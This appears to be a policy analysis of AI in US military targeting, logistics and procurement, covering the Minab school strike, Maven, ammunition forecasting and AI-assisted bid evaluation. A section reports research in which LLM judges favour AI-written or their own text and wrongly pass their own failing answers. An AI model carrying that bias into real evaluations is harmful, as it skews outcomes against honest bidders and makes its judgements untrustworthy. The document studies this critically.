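On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the provincial governor put the time at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after American and Israeli strikes began. The newspaper's early death toll was at least 175. O'Connor's more recent figure is 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children, and a UN mission reported 157 deaths.

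There is strong evidence that the United States fired the missiles. Just Security, a website on national security law, identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate in this war. US officials have also confirmed American involvement to several news organisations. The school lay within the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to an Associated Press analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in July, the building was once part of the base, but the Iranians later fenced it off and converted it into a school.

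It is much less clear why the US military struck a school. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. The compound was probably on a target list that the United States had built over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school, but analysts either missed this information or failed to add it to the database. Reviewers would also have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. The experts Albergotti cited did not know whether anyone had asked for one.

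Other reports add to this account and partly conflict with it. Several outlets cited by Just Security reported that a preliminary military inquiry attributed the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. In July, three sources told CNN about repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and senior officials reportedly ignored those warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises the sources' claims.

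Bloomberg's investigation in September put more emphasis on AI. It cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who listed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing factors. This summary comes from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article whose headline goes further than the findings it describes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

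These reports could all be true. An analyst may have entered the compound as a military target years ago, MSS may have recommended it from that entry, and staff may have relied on the recommendation without checking the site again. But "recommended" could mean that the software proposed the site by itself or moved an existing target up a list. To settle this, outsiders would need to know who or what selected the site, how old the images that reviewers saw were, and whether anyone compared them with newer ones. The public record does not establish whether the strike would have happened without MSS.

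Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported. He also said the use of AI in the strike had not crossed Anthropic's "red lines", according to Iran Herald's *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, a repost from the Russian state outlet RT. Amodei's two statements are compatible because Anthropic's restrictions covered fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and a strike that a person approved would involve neither. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* judged from the analyses then available that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played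 a decisive part in choosing the target.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since US forces require human approval for such strikes. But approval alone doesn't show how much the person checked or what she could see.

The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. In March, CENTCOM declined to comment on whether AI had a role, citing the pending investigation. In July, members of Congress demanded the results, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

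### How AI could improve checking

Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the Minab strike, because software can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and an internet search could have found the school. This is plausible, since image comparison can detect changes like the site's new walls and entrance. However, the comparison would have helped only if someone had run it on this site and acted on the result. If CNN's sources are right, officials had already ignored warnings from people.

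AI could also give reviewers more time to think. Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, said in a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. At that rough ratio, 14 minutes of analysis took about eight hours of work. If software did all the gathering, a reviewer with 14 minutes per target could study each one for as long as before, but commanders can also use the time saved to strike more targets.

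Faster intelligence sometimes makes crews safer. According to The Washington Institute, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which helped American crews avoid Iranian threats. A false warning may send a plane on an unnecessary detour, but that is much less harmful than firing a missile at the wrong building, so it makes sense to check warnings less closely than targets.

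A force could test whether AI improves checking by planting known errors in practice target lists, such as a clinic still listed as a barracks, and comparing how many errors teams catch with and without AI in the same amount of time. During operations, it could record how long reviewers spend on each target, whether they open the original images, and how often they reject a recommendation. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking, and the results of the planted-error tests would help to distinguish between the two. After the strikes, investigators could compare the reviewers' decisions with their own findings, including how many civilians died.

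Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies current military tasks could lead to the same error faster. He added that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Palantir may now see a market for these features. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection as preparation for a divided Washington. Buyers could test that pitch by asking Palantir to show how many planted errors its tools help reviewers catch.

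### When an agent acts before anyone looks

An AI agent can complete several steps before it shows a reviewer anything. For example, an agent might take a site from a target list, find an image of it, search for protected buildings nearby, choose a weapon and draft the strike order. The officer who receives this package may have the same 14 minutes as before, but she now has five steps to check.

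Small error rates add up over several steps. If an agent gets each of five steps right 98 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole package is right about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). In practice the errors are often linked. If the agent picks an image taken before a school opened, its search for protected buildings may find nothing, the weapon may suit the building and the order may be well written. An officer who checked only these later steps would find nothing wrong, because the agent would have carried out each of them correctly.

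The officer's role also changes if the agent continues unless someone stops it. She then holds a veto, and if she is busy or distracted, the agent goes ahead. A force can avoid this by requiring approval before any step that is hard to reverse, such as sending an order to a weapon crew. It can also make the agent pause earlier, for example to show the date of the image it has chosen, so that a person could catch a mistake in seconds. Each pause slows the agent, and the force bought it for its speed, so there will be pressure to remove pauses that rarely reveal a problem.

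It is uncertain how much of this work agents will do in targeting. People who know Palantir's plans told Albergotti that the company expects LLMs to take on more of the planning, and that the models could eventually suggest strategies or even make targeting decisions on their own. He wrote in March 2026 that the models could not yet do this, and that neither Palantir nor the military had shown any desire to remove people from the process altogether. But agents could take over most of the earlier steps even if a person still approves every strike.

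## AI in military logistics and supply

Commanders can use only the weapons, parts and fuel that have reached them, so logistics software can affect an operation months before anyone picks a target. Its errors also tend to surface late. An analyst may catch a false detection within minutes, but a bad ammunition forecast can go unnoticed until a unit runs short.

Section 347 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2026 authorises trials of commercial AI logistics tools in two exercises, after which the commanders must brief Congress on the effects. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports the measure and calls logistics a "lower-risk, higher-reward" use of AI. That seems right for most individual decisions, since a late delivery of spare parts rarely causes deaths and people usually have time to correct the mistake. But an error in stock levels affects every operation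 that draws on the stock.

### From targeting into supply

Croxton reported that by September 2026 MSS had spread beyond targeting to take in data on logistics, supply chains, budgets and readiness (how much of a force is fit to deploy). Soldiers drove some of this spread by building what they needed inside the platform.

The 18th Airborne Corps had trouble telling its targeting staff how much ammunition was left because logistics planners had to keep contacting units and adding up the figures by hand. In spring 2025 the planners noticed that AFATDS, the Army's system for controlling artillery fire, already logged the rounds used in each mission. They charted ammunition stocks in MSS with tools that need little or no code, and Palantir's engineers linked the chart to the firing log. In *From Reactive to Proactive*, Payne and Tan (2026) give an unusually frank account of the results for members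 of the corps's logistics staff. The link was unstable during a five-day exercise in May because the artillery terminal's network address kept changing. In August it held for a whole exercise and also fed rival products from Govini and Rune Technologies. Rune's software used the data to generate resupply options.

The chart still depends on soldiers at the guns, who have to enter the type and number of rounds by hand into AFATDS, a system more than 30 years old. The corps therefore still uses ordinary status reports to check what it has. A wrong entry makes the chart wrong, and staff may trust one that updates in near-real time more than they would trust yesterday's spreadsheet.

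### Forecasting demand for ammunition and parts

Demand forecasting software normally uses data on past consumption, planned training or operations, stock on hand and delivery times. It estimates how much of each item a unit will use over the coming weeks and may suggest an order, which a supply planner then approves or changes.

The contractor LMI built a forecasting tool for the Army's Joint Munitions Command. It produces over 6,000 forecasts a month, and the company reports that it cut forecasting error by more than 40 percent compared with the old system. The value of that improvement depends on the original error. A fall from 50 to 30 percent and a fall from 10 to 6 percent are both 40 percent reductions, but the first would still leave planners with poor forecasts.

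The Marine Corps is testing a tool called Manifest, from the company Tagup. It combines records of maintenance, service requests and inventory with data on more than 4 million vendors and 16 million parts, including where the vendors are and how long they take to deliver. It gives planners several options for what to store where, with the effects of each on cost, readiness and risk. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) reports that gathering these data by hand can take several days, and that the Marines' Pacific command wants to see if Manifest can do it in hours.

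Tagup also told Defense One that Manifest had reduced purchasing costs in Marine medical logistics by 25 percent and the amount of materiel handled by 30 percent, "with no compromise to readiness". The savings are plausible, because military stores often hold things that nobody uses. The claim about readiness is harder to check in peacetime, because a field hospital in the first week of a war may need bandages that looked surplus in an ordinary year.

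Major General Gavin Gardner, whose command supplies the Army in the Pacific, said the command "just can't afford to" store everything and uses AI to help decide what to keep near possible fighting, according to Defense One's *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (2026).

In September 2026 the Army awarded a Palantir subsidiary $48.1 million to build ammunition-management software. It will replace nine systems and track munitions from planning and production through storage to firing or disposal. The company has 12 months to develop the software, so there are no results yet. It will then support the software for five years. Terrill (2026), in *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*, reported that the Army chose Palantir in a three-phase competition lasting six weeks. The criteria included the ability to combine data from old systems, make forecasts, and serve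 soldiers with weak or no network connections.

The Army wants to fix fairly basic faults, including missing records that a better model can't make up for. An article in an Army journal, summarised by Terrill, found that lower-level forecasts often rely on assumptions and historical trends instead of units' scheduled training. If a unit moves a live-fire exercise from May to September, the change may not reach the other systems in time. Govini's *From Factory to Fight* describes similar gaps and adds that people often enter consumption data by hand, hours or days late. Govini sells competing software and benefits from this diagnosis, but the Army's own officers largely agree with it.

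TAMIS, one of the older systems, also shows how forecasts gain authority. The U.S. Army's *Munitions Sustainment* explains that TAMIS calculates, validates, approves and distributes ammunition authorisations, which determine how much a unit may draw. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Army fields new system for sweeping munitions planning, management* that the Army planned to retire TAMIS on 30 October 2026 and replace it with the first part of TACTMIS. Palantir had only just started its 12-month project by then, so TACTMIS is probably a separate product.

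### How a forecast becomes a limit on operations

A common rule in inventory planning sets a reorder point, the stock level at which a planner should place the next order:

reorder point = dL + zs√L

Here d is the average daily demand and L is the lead time, the number of days between order and delivery. The first term, dL, is the expected demand during the lead time. The second term is a safety stock for days when demand is above average. It grows with s, the usual daily variation, and with z, a safety factor set by how much risk of running out the planner will accept.

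Suppose an artillery unit fires an average of 40 rounds a day, with a standard deviation of 12, and waits 90 days for a delivery (all figures are invented). For a roughly 95 percent chance that stocks last until delivery, z is 1.65 and the reorder point is 40 × 90 + 1.65 × 12 × √90, or about 3,788 rounds.

Now suppose the software forecasts 32 rounds a day, which is 20 percent too low. The reorder point falls by 720 rounds, or 18 days of actual use, to about 3,068. If the planner orders when stocks reach that level and the unit keeps firing 40 rounds a day, it will run out after about 77 days and wait another 13 for the delivery. To avoid that, the commander has to cut firing to about 34 rounds a day, so the low forecast has much the same effect as an order to fight less intensively.

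The safety stock in this example is only 188 rounds, less than five days of use. It covers ordinary variation in daily use but is far too small to cover an error in the estimated average. A more cautious z helps little, since raising the chance that the stock lasts to 99 percent would add only about 77 rounds. The √L term also assumes that each day's use is independent of the day before, but in a battle, days of heavy firing tend to cluster. In the extreme case where use is equally far above average every day, the safety stock would have to be zsL, or 1,782 rounds.

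Rationing can also distort the next forecast. Once the unit limits itself to 34 rounds a day, its records show a demand of 34, and a model trained on those records may underestimate demand again. Units can prevent this by recording how much they requested as well as how much they fired.

### Peacetime data and wartime demand

A model that perfectly predicts how much ammunition units use in training may still be badly wrong about a war. The 18th Airborne Corps had little useful past data, so it used a simple rule that assumed units would fire their full daily ration and every resupply mission would succeed. Payne and Tan call both assumptions flawed. The first overstates use on quiet days, and the second overstates supply when the enemy is attacking convoys.

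One proposal is to forecast ammunition demand from planned targets. Weaponeering tables list the type and number of munitions needed to engage a target successfully. If MSS displayed these figures in its target-management application, staff could see how much ammunition a strike would use before approving it, and logistics planners would learn of a surge in demand before the strikes began. The display would also bring supply considerations into targeting. A commander who saw that a strike would use a tenth of the remaining missiles might choose another weapon or leave the target alone, which could be a good decision if the stock figure was right.

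The war with Iran showed how quickly wartime demand can use up stocks. After five months of operations, US forces had used roughly half their pre-war Patriot and THAAD interceptors and about a third of their Tomahawk missiles, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* reports more than 1,500 Patriot interceptors fired and fewer than 830 left, which suggests that US forces used closer to two-thirds of their Patriots. The figures may come from different dates or cover different versions of the missile. Mortar rounds, artillery shells and ordinary bombs remained plentiful.

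These shortages affected top-level decisions. When President Trump was considering a large new attack on Iran, General Caine reportedly told a White House meeting he was concerned about falling stocks of interceptors. He believed the low stocks would make major operations riskier but not rule them out, according to reporting summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Trump hits pause on Iran war, amid reports of depleted US munitions*. Trump then paused. Stocks were probably one of several considerations, so the episode suggests that supply influences such decisions but is weaker evidence that it decided this one.

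Small Wars Journal, drawing on two analyses of US stocks, describes the shortage as at least a decade in the making, so it would be unfair to blame AI for it. In The Cipher Brief's *America's Exquisite Class Weapons Shortage*, the missile-defence analyst Tom Karako calls US estimates of the stocks the country needs "dramatically too low", pointing to missile use in Ukraine, the Red Sea and earlier strikes on Iran. A model trained on consumption data from quieter years would repeat that underestimate, and planners might find it more convincing because it came with a precise number.

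### Predicting equipment failure

Predictive maintenance uses evidence about the condition of each helicopter part to decide when it needs attention. Traditionally, maintainers replace parts on a fixed schedule or wait until they break. With predictive maintenance, sensors might record vibration and temperature in a gearbox. Software compares the readings with maintenance records from gearboxes that failed, and warns the crew when a part is likely to fail soon. A maintainer then inspects or replaces the part, and a supply clerk orders another.

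The Pentagon first issued a policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found that the services had begun pilot projects but did not regularly replace parts based on predictions. The possible gains were large, since the Pentagon was spending about $90 billion a year to maintain weapon systems. Officials gave examples in which predictions might have prevented accidents involving Apache helicopters and F/A-18 jets, but acknowledged that these examples came from limited experience. The services generally lacked the measurements to show whether predictive maintenance worked.

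Parts-ordering rules and maintainers' attitudes, as well as money and software, limited the military's use of predictive maintenance. Axios' *Palantir's $10 billion Army contract continues its D.C. win streak* (2025) notes that Palantir won an $85 million Army agreement for predictive maintenance and supply-chain work. At the time, however, the services were only beginning to let units order parts before the old ones broke. Without that permission, a crew that received an accurate warning could still have to wait for the part to fail. Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (2022) also highlights GAO's finding that ordinary maintainers showed little enthusiasm for predictive maintenance.

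False alarms are one possible reason for such reluctance. Suppose 10 of 1,000 gearboxes will fail next month, and a model catches 9 of them but also flags 5 percent of the 990 healthy ones, or about 50. Maintainers would then receive about 59 warnings, only 9 of them real, from a model that sounds accurate. Inspecting all 59 gearboxes is still sensible if a failure could bring down a helicopter, but probably not for a cheap part in a truck. If crews replace the gearboxes without inspecting them, they also replace about 50 good ones, which the demand forecast may count as normal consumption.

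GAO made four recommendations to each service. By January 2026 it had recorded 9 of the 16 as implemented:

| Service | Office in charge | Implementation plan | Metrics and goals | Monitoring of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Army | Done | Done | Open | Open |
| Air Force | Done | Done | Open | Open |
| Marine Corps | Done | Open | Open | Open |

Every service has put somebody in charge of predictive maintenance, but only the Navy has satisfied GAO that it measures results. It tracks hours of scheduled and unscheduled maintenance per flight hour and the average time between failures. The Army expected to develop its metrics in 2027, around the time its first predictive-maintenance programmes of record were due. The Air Force had hoped to finish its metrics by December 2025 but had not updated GAO a month later. In the Marine Corps' case, the Navy Department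 objected that predictive maintenance does not suit every weapon. This is reasonable, because some parts fail without any sign that a sensor could detect, but the Marines still need a plan for the parts that do show signs.

### Routing supplies under attack

Routing software uses threat intelligence, terrain and weather data to propose a route for a truck, ship or aircraft. The U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* describes tools that steer convoys away from ambushes and missile zones, and planning programs called Thunderforge and Stormbreaker that simulate several ways to supply a force. A movement officer chooses among the options. There is little public evidence of results. The closest is an August 2025 exercise in which Rune's software produced resupply options from live firing data, but an exercise cannot show how many convoys would survive in combat.

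Efficient routing can make convoys easier to attack. A program that always picks the fastest road will keep choosing the same one until conditions change, so an enemy who notices the pattern can ambush convoys there. General Randall Reed, the head of US Transportation Command, has called supply systems built for perfect knowledge and just-in-time delivery a "self-induced vulnerability". He proposed using AI to randomise routes instead (Lawrence, 2026, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*).

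A convoy might have a choice of three roads to a base, which take four, five and six hours, and face an enemy who can ambush only one road at a time. If convoys always use the fastest road, the trip takes four hours, but the enemy can predict the route. If software picks a road at random, with equal probability, the average trip takes five hours and the enemy has only a one-in-three chance of choosing the right road. A planner could also use the fastest road somewhat more often, as long as the choice on any given day remains hard to guess.

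Randomising works less well if the enemy can alter the data. False reports of mines on two of the roads would push every convoy onto the third. Reed warned that adversaries could manipulate algorithms and cause "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence", and also listed scarce data and flawed synthetic data as unsolved problems. Developers are tempted to use synthetic data, which they generate by computer, because the United States has few recent records of supplying a force under attack by a major power. But a model trained on simulated ambushes learns how its developers expect the enemy to behave, which may be quite different from what the enemy does.

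More vehicles would give planners more routes. Gardner's command already uses autonomous boats in the Pacific, and he would like between 30 and 100 medium-sized ones spread from Korea to Australia. US minimum-crew rules still hinder wider use, particularly when boats enter ports.

### Tracing suppliers several tiers down

An armed force usually knows its direct suppliers, but it knows much less about the companies that supply them (the second tier) or the suppliers of those companies. Tracing software combines purchasing, shipping and company records to map these links and highlight weak points. For example, if two firms make batteries for the same missile and both buy a chemical from one plant, a fire there could stop both production lines and leave the force without a backup. An official who learns of this shared supplier in time can stockpile the chemical or find a second source.

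Exiger, a supply-chain AI company, sells software of this kind to the Army and has combined it with Palantir's platform for Army Materiel Command. In Design & Development Today's *Exiger, Palantir Join Forces to Accelerate Operational Readiness*, Palantir's head of defence, Mike Gallagher, says the work will "integrate production decisions with battlefield demands". This is a seller's promise, and measured results are hard to find. Two useful measures would be the number of hidden dependencies the software found that buyers later confirmed, and the number of those that buyers then removed.

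Supply-chain records are also incomplete, since companies often treat the names of their suppliers as trade secrets. A plant with no links on the map may be unimportant, or its customers may not have disclosed that they buy from it. The software can also infer a link that does not exist, perhaps by confusing two companies with similar names, which could cause an innocent firm to lose business.

### Linking supply data back to procurement

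Cameron Stanley of the CDAO wants to connect these uses. Harper reported that Stanley thinks the Pentagon is good at using data tactically but does not understand its data architecture as a whole, and that it has underestimated how long wars last. Stanley wants to connect logistics "all the way back to procurement", and to suppliers' work before the government owns the goods, so that officials know how to prepare now for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days.

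Shared data could fix a supply chain problem in which each company adds a margin to the orders it receives. If a force's consumption rises by 10 percent and three successive suppliers each add another 10 percent to be safe, the orders that reach the factory rise by about 46 percent (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). A factory that could see actual consumption would have less reason to overreact.

Payne and Tan imagine a battery's firing record automatically triggering a new production requirement at a factory. This would save time, but a typing error at the gun could then reach the factory unchecked. If a soldier enters 400 rounds instead of 40, an officer who reads the status report may notice. An automatic system would need a limit on order size, with a person checking anything above it.

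Accurate delivery times may be the most useful information suppliers can provide. In the invented artillery example, if supplier records show a lead time of 180 days instead of 90, the reorder point rises from 3,788 rounds to about 7,466. A planner using the old figure would order far too late, even with a perfect forecast of demand. Correcting the figure takes seconds, but the Army would then have to fund nearly twice the stock, and the factory would still need 180 days to deliver it.

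## AI inside the procurement process

Logistics officers use stock data to decide what to order this month, and budget officials can use the same data to decide what the force should buy over several years. AI tools can help with both decisions, and with drafting requirements, finding suppliers and comparing bids. A mistake at any of these stages can shape a contract that lasts for years.

### From a shortfall to a contract

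If a command keeps failing to spot small drones near its bases, the pattern is easier to notice when every base files its incident reports on one platform. MSS is starting to serve this purpose. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports Stanley as saying that MSS was expanding into modelling, simulation and the disposition of forces, and that the war with Iran had highlighted a need for better visibility of munitions stocks.

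The command then needs money, and MSS now takes in budgeting data. The system might only chart past spending, or it might recommend how to divide next year's funds. A chart would leave the official to choose between radars and extra guards, but a ranked list of options would influence her choice much as a ranked list of weapons influences a commander's.

Next, an official writes the requirement. Pentagon staff can get help from an LLM through GenAI.mil, an internal website that opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, though access alone doesn't show how many requirements they have drafted with it. An LLM can turn rough notes into a tidy draft in minutes. It may also add features that sound sensible because they appear in many product descriptions, such as "a single AI-enabled map of all threats". If the official leaves that in as a mandatory feature, a company that makes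 an excellent radar but no map can't bid.

Officials then do market research to find out who could supply the product. Tools such as Govini's Ark, which analyses suppliers and purchases, can search far more companies than a person could. Vendors advertise the number of companies in their databases, but a large number is little evidence that a tool finds the right ones. A small firm that has never sold to the government, for example, may have left few records to find.

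Screening can remove companies before anyone reads their bids. Supplier-tracing software can flag a bidder as having a hostile foreign owner, but the link may be false. An agency could prevent most of the harm by showing the company the evidence and letting it reply before excluding it.

After awarding a contract, buyers can use software to check invoices against deliveries and contract terms. The results are harder to trust when the contractor also runs the platform, because some of the evidence about its performance comes from its own logs. For example, a rising number of users helps to justify renewing a licence, even if many of them rarely log in.

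### The feedback loop

A platform's supplier can benefit from this process without anyone deliberately favouring it. In the drone example, MSS records the missed drones, and officials conclude from the records that the bases need a better way to combine their sensors. Palantir's engineers already work beside the users, so the company hears about the problem early and offers an app. The app produces more data, which may point to the next purchase.

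The records are also incomplete. They might show that a warning reached the guards four minutes late, but not that the guards had slept only three hours. Problems that software can fix are therefore more likely to become requirements than problems that need more staff. The loop can still be useful, because a supplier that sees a fault early can often fix it quickly, and the app may be the best remedy available.

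Stanley describes the link between operations and purchasing as unfinished. According to Harper, he called it a challenge "that we are actually attacking right now", and he named no purchase that had resulted from it. One recent contract is consistent with such a link. In September 2026, the month Stanley spoke about munitions visibility, the Army chose Palantir to build its new ammunition-management software. But Army officers had already documented the old systems' faults, and Palantir won a competition for the work, so the timing doesn't show that MSS data shaped the requirement or the award. To show that it did, investigators would need a requirement that relied on MSS data, and evidence that officials using other sources would have bought something different.

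The August 2026 memo promoting Palantir's software is not an example of this loop, because the pressure to buy came from senior officials, not from data.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

American procurement rules already deal with a related problem, the "impaired objectivity" conflict, which arises when a contractor's work for the government could affect its other interests. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), a ruling on a disputed Army contract, gives as typical examples a firm that evaluates its own earlier work and one that makes recommendations about its own or a competitor's products. Contracting officers must look for such conflicts as early as possible. A separate rule generally bars a company that writes the specifications for a purchase from competing to supply it.

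The ruling concerned a contract for test support at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. TRAX, a losing bidder, argued that the winner, Southwest Range Services, might have to test equipment from its own affiliates. The Army took sworn statements from company officers and obtained a list of everything the affiliates had delivered to the Pentagon since April 2024. It then consulted staff at the range, who found no evidence that Southwest Range Services had been responsible for testing any of it. GAO accepted the Army's conclusion and wrote that a protester needs "hard facts", not just suspicion.

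The staff at White Sands could check a list of products, but it is much harder to trace whether a default setting on a platform's dashboard made one shortfall look more urgent than another. A supplier that only displays the government's own data may not count as giving advice. An agency could reduce the risk by having people with no ties to the supplier confirm the shortfall from other sources. It could also give all bidders the data the existing supplier can see, because a company that has watched the missed drones for a year can write a much better bid than one that learns about them from a four-page notice.

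### Experiments on LLM evaluators

Evaluators may be using generative AI to summarise proposals, list their strengths and weaknesses, and draft technical findings, often without telling bidders, according to National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026). Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has acknowledged in several recent solicitations that it uses AI to assist with bid evaluation. "Assist" could mean finding a paragraph or proposing a score. If an LLM proposes scores, it may favour bids that an LLM helped to write.

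Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested this preference with descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one text by a person and one by an LLM. The researchers asked LLMs to choose between the two, showing each pair in both orders. They also asked people, because the AI text might simply have been better. These are the results for text by GPT-4:

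| Item | LLMs chose the AI text | People chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the text, the gap was smaller for papers and disappeared for films. Only 13 research assistants supplied the human choices, so those figures are rough, but the gap for products is too large to dismiss for that reason. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", where people must pay for a good LLM to avoid discrimination. In procurement, small suppliers who write their own bids would face this tax.

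An LLM might also prefer text from its own model to text from other models. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested three models on summaries and linked this self-preference to the models' ability to recognise their own writing. Later results are mixed. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the data on products, papers and films. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis would very probably have detected a five-point effect but could easily have missed one of two or three points. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this business interest.

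The re-analysis also found that, in a typical run, the order of the two texts alone decided about 40 percent of the choices. An agency that showed an LLM two bids only once, in alphabetical order, could give one company an advantage because of its name.

Newer models have shown stronger self-preference on other tasks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), LLMs ranked eight models' answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own model's answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Neither the quality of the answers nor their order explained the difference.

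Bid evaluators usually assess proposals against stated criteria, so the most relevant study may be *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), in which LLM judges checked each answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria. On tasks where a program could determine the correct verdict, judges could be more than 50 percent more likely to wrongly pass a failing answer if it was their own. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 10 percent of other models' failing answers would wrongly pass more than 15 percent of its own. On medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points. But two Llama models were less likely to wrongly pass their own answers than those of unrelated models.

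Self-preference therefore seems to vary with the model and the task. Żatuchin cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own text and nine were biased against it. An agency can't predict even the direction of the bias without testing the model it plans to use.

None of these experiments used defence bids, so applying them to contract awards is an inference. Bids contain prices, staffing tables and records of past work, which leave less room for style than a film summary does. But a bid can run to hundreds of pages, and an evaluator who reads only an LLM's summary won't see how much the bid's style affected the summary.

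### How a small bias changes a winner

Suppose Bid A deserves 84 points out of 100 and Bid B deserves 82. The company behind Bid B polished its text with an LLM, and the LLM evaluator gives that style three extra points. All the figures are invented.

| | Deserved score | Bias | LLM's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid A, written by people | 84 | 0 | 84 |
| Bid B, polished by an LLM | 82 | +3 | 85 |

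Bid A, the better bid, loses by one point. It would still have won with a ten-point lead, so the bias matters mainly in close competitions. The preferences of five human evaluators may partly cancel out, but asking the same LLM five times would probably repeat the same bias. If many agencies used that model, the company behind Bid A could repeatedly lose close competitions.

A general preference for AI text makes little difference if both companies write their bids with an LLM. A preference for text from the evaluator's own model could still make a difference, and companies might exploit it by using whichever model the agency gives its staff.

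American defence evaluators often use ratings and lists of strengths instead of points. In the White Sands competition, both companies received "Outstanding" ratings on mission capability, the most important factor. The deciding official then compared their individual strengths and chose the bid that cost $29.4 million more. In such a competition, a biased LLM could affect the result by listing one extra strength for one company.

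### Decisions reserved for officials

US law reserves some decisions, called inherently governmental functions, for public officials. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes a notice in which the government promises that it "will not delegate decision-making authority to any AI tool". This promise keeps formal authority with officials, but an official could sign every award herself and still take all her reasons from an LLM.

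The rules for negotiated contracts require the deciding official to use independent judgment and document it. PubKGroup, a publisher that covers government contracts, predicts that the first protest to succeed over an LLM evaluation will probably do so because the agency failed to document its decision.

Agencies already lose cases because they fail to explain their evaluations adequately, even when nobody alleges that they misused AI. In January 2026, the US Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order because the Army had not explained its technical evaluation well enough for the court to review it (Perry, 2026, *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*).

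LLMs could make poor records harder to recognise. An official who has already chosen a winner can ask an LLM for a fluent justification based on reasons she never considered. A more useful record would keep the LLM's original output and the evaluator's changes to it, and cite the page of the bid that supports each strength or weakness so that others could check it.

### Bid protests and rulings on AI

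A losing bidder can protest to GAO or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. GAO upheld 14 percent of the protests it decided on the merits in fiscal year 2025, and unreasonable technical evaluations were among the most common reasons. That percentage understates how often protests lead to a correction, because many end early when the agency agrees to fix a problem.

To win at GAO, a protester must show that the agency made an error and that the protester would have had a substantial chance of winning the contract without the error. A company that complains about AI must therefore show that evaluators used it, that it caused a mistake, and that the mistake could have changed the award.

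GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026) shows how such a complaint can fail. Salient, which had lost a contract for cloud services that support federal background checks, alleged that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. The agency attested that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids. Salient did not respond, so GAO dismissed the allegation as abandoned. The agency's statement did not rule out that the evaluators had used an LLM to summarise what they read. Salient's bid was also about $78 million higher than the winner's, and GAO found that even the highest ratings on both disputed factors would not have given Salient a substantial chance of winning.

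TRAX made its AI allegation later, in a lawsuit over the White Sands contract. The Army had already conceded one error to GAO. Evaluators had marked down TRAX's plan for reassigning existing staff because they thought it would mirror the range's organisational structure, which it did not propose. In the lawsuit, TRAX calls the error a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody checked. It also complains that the Army's records don't show whether a person or an AI tool identified the winner's strengths, Washington Technology reported.

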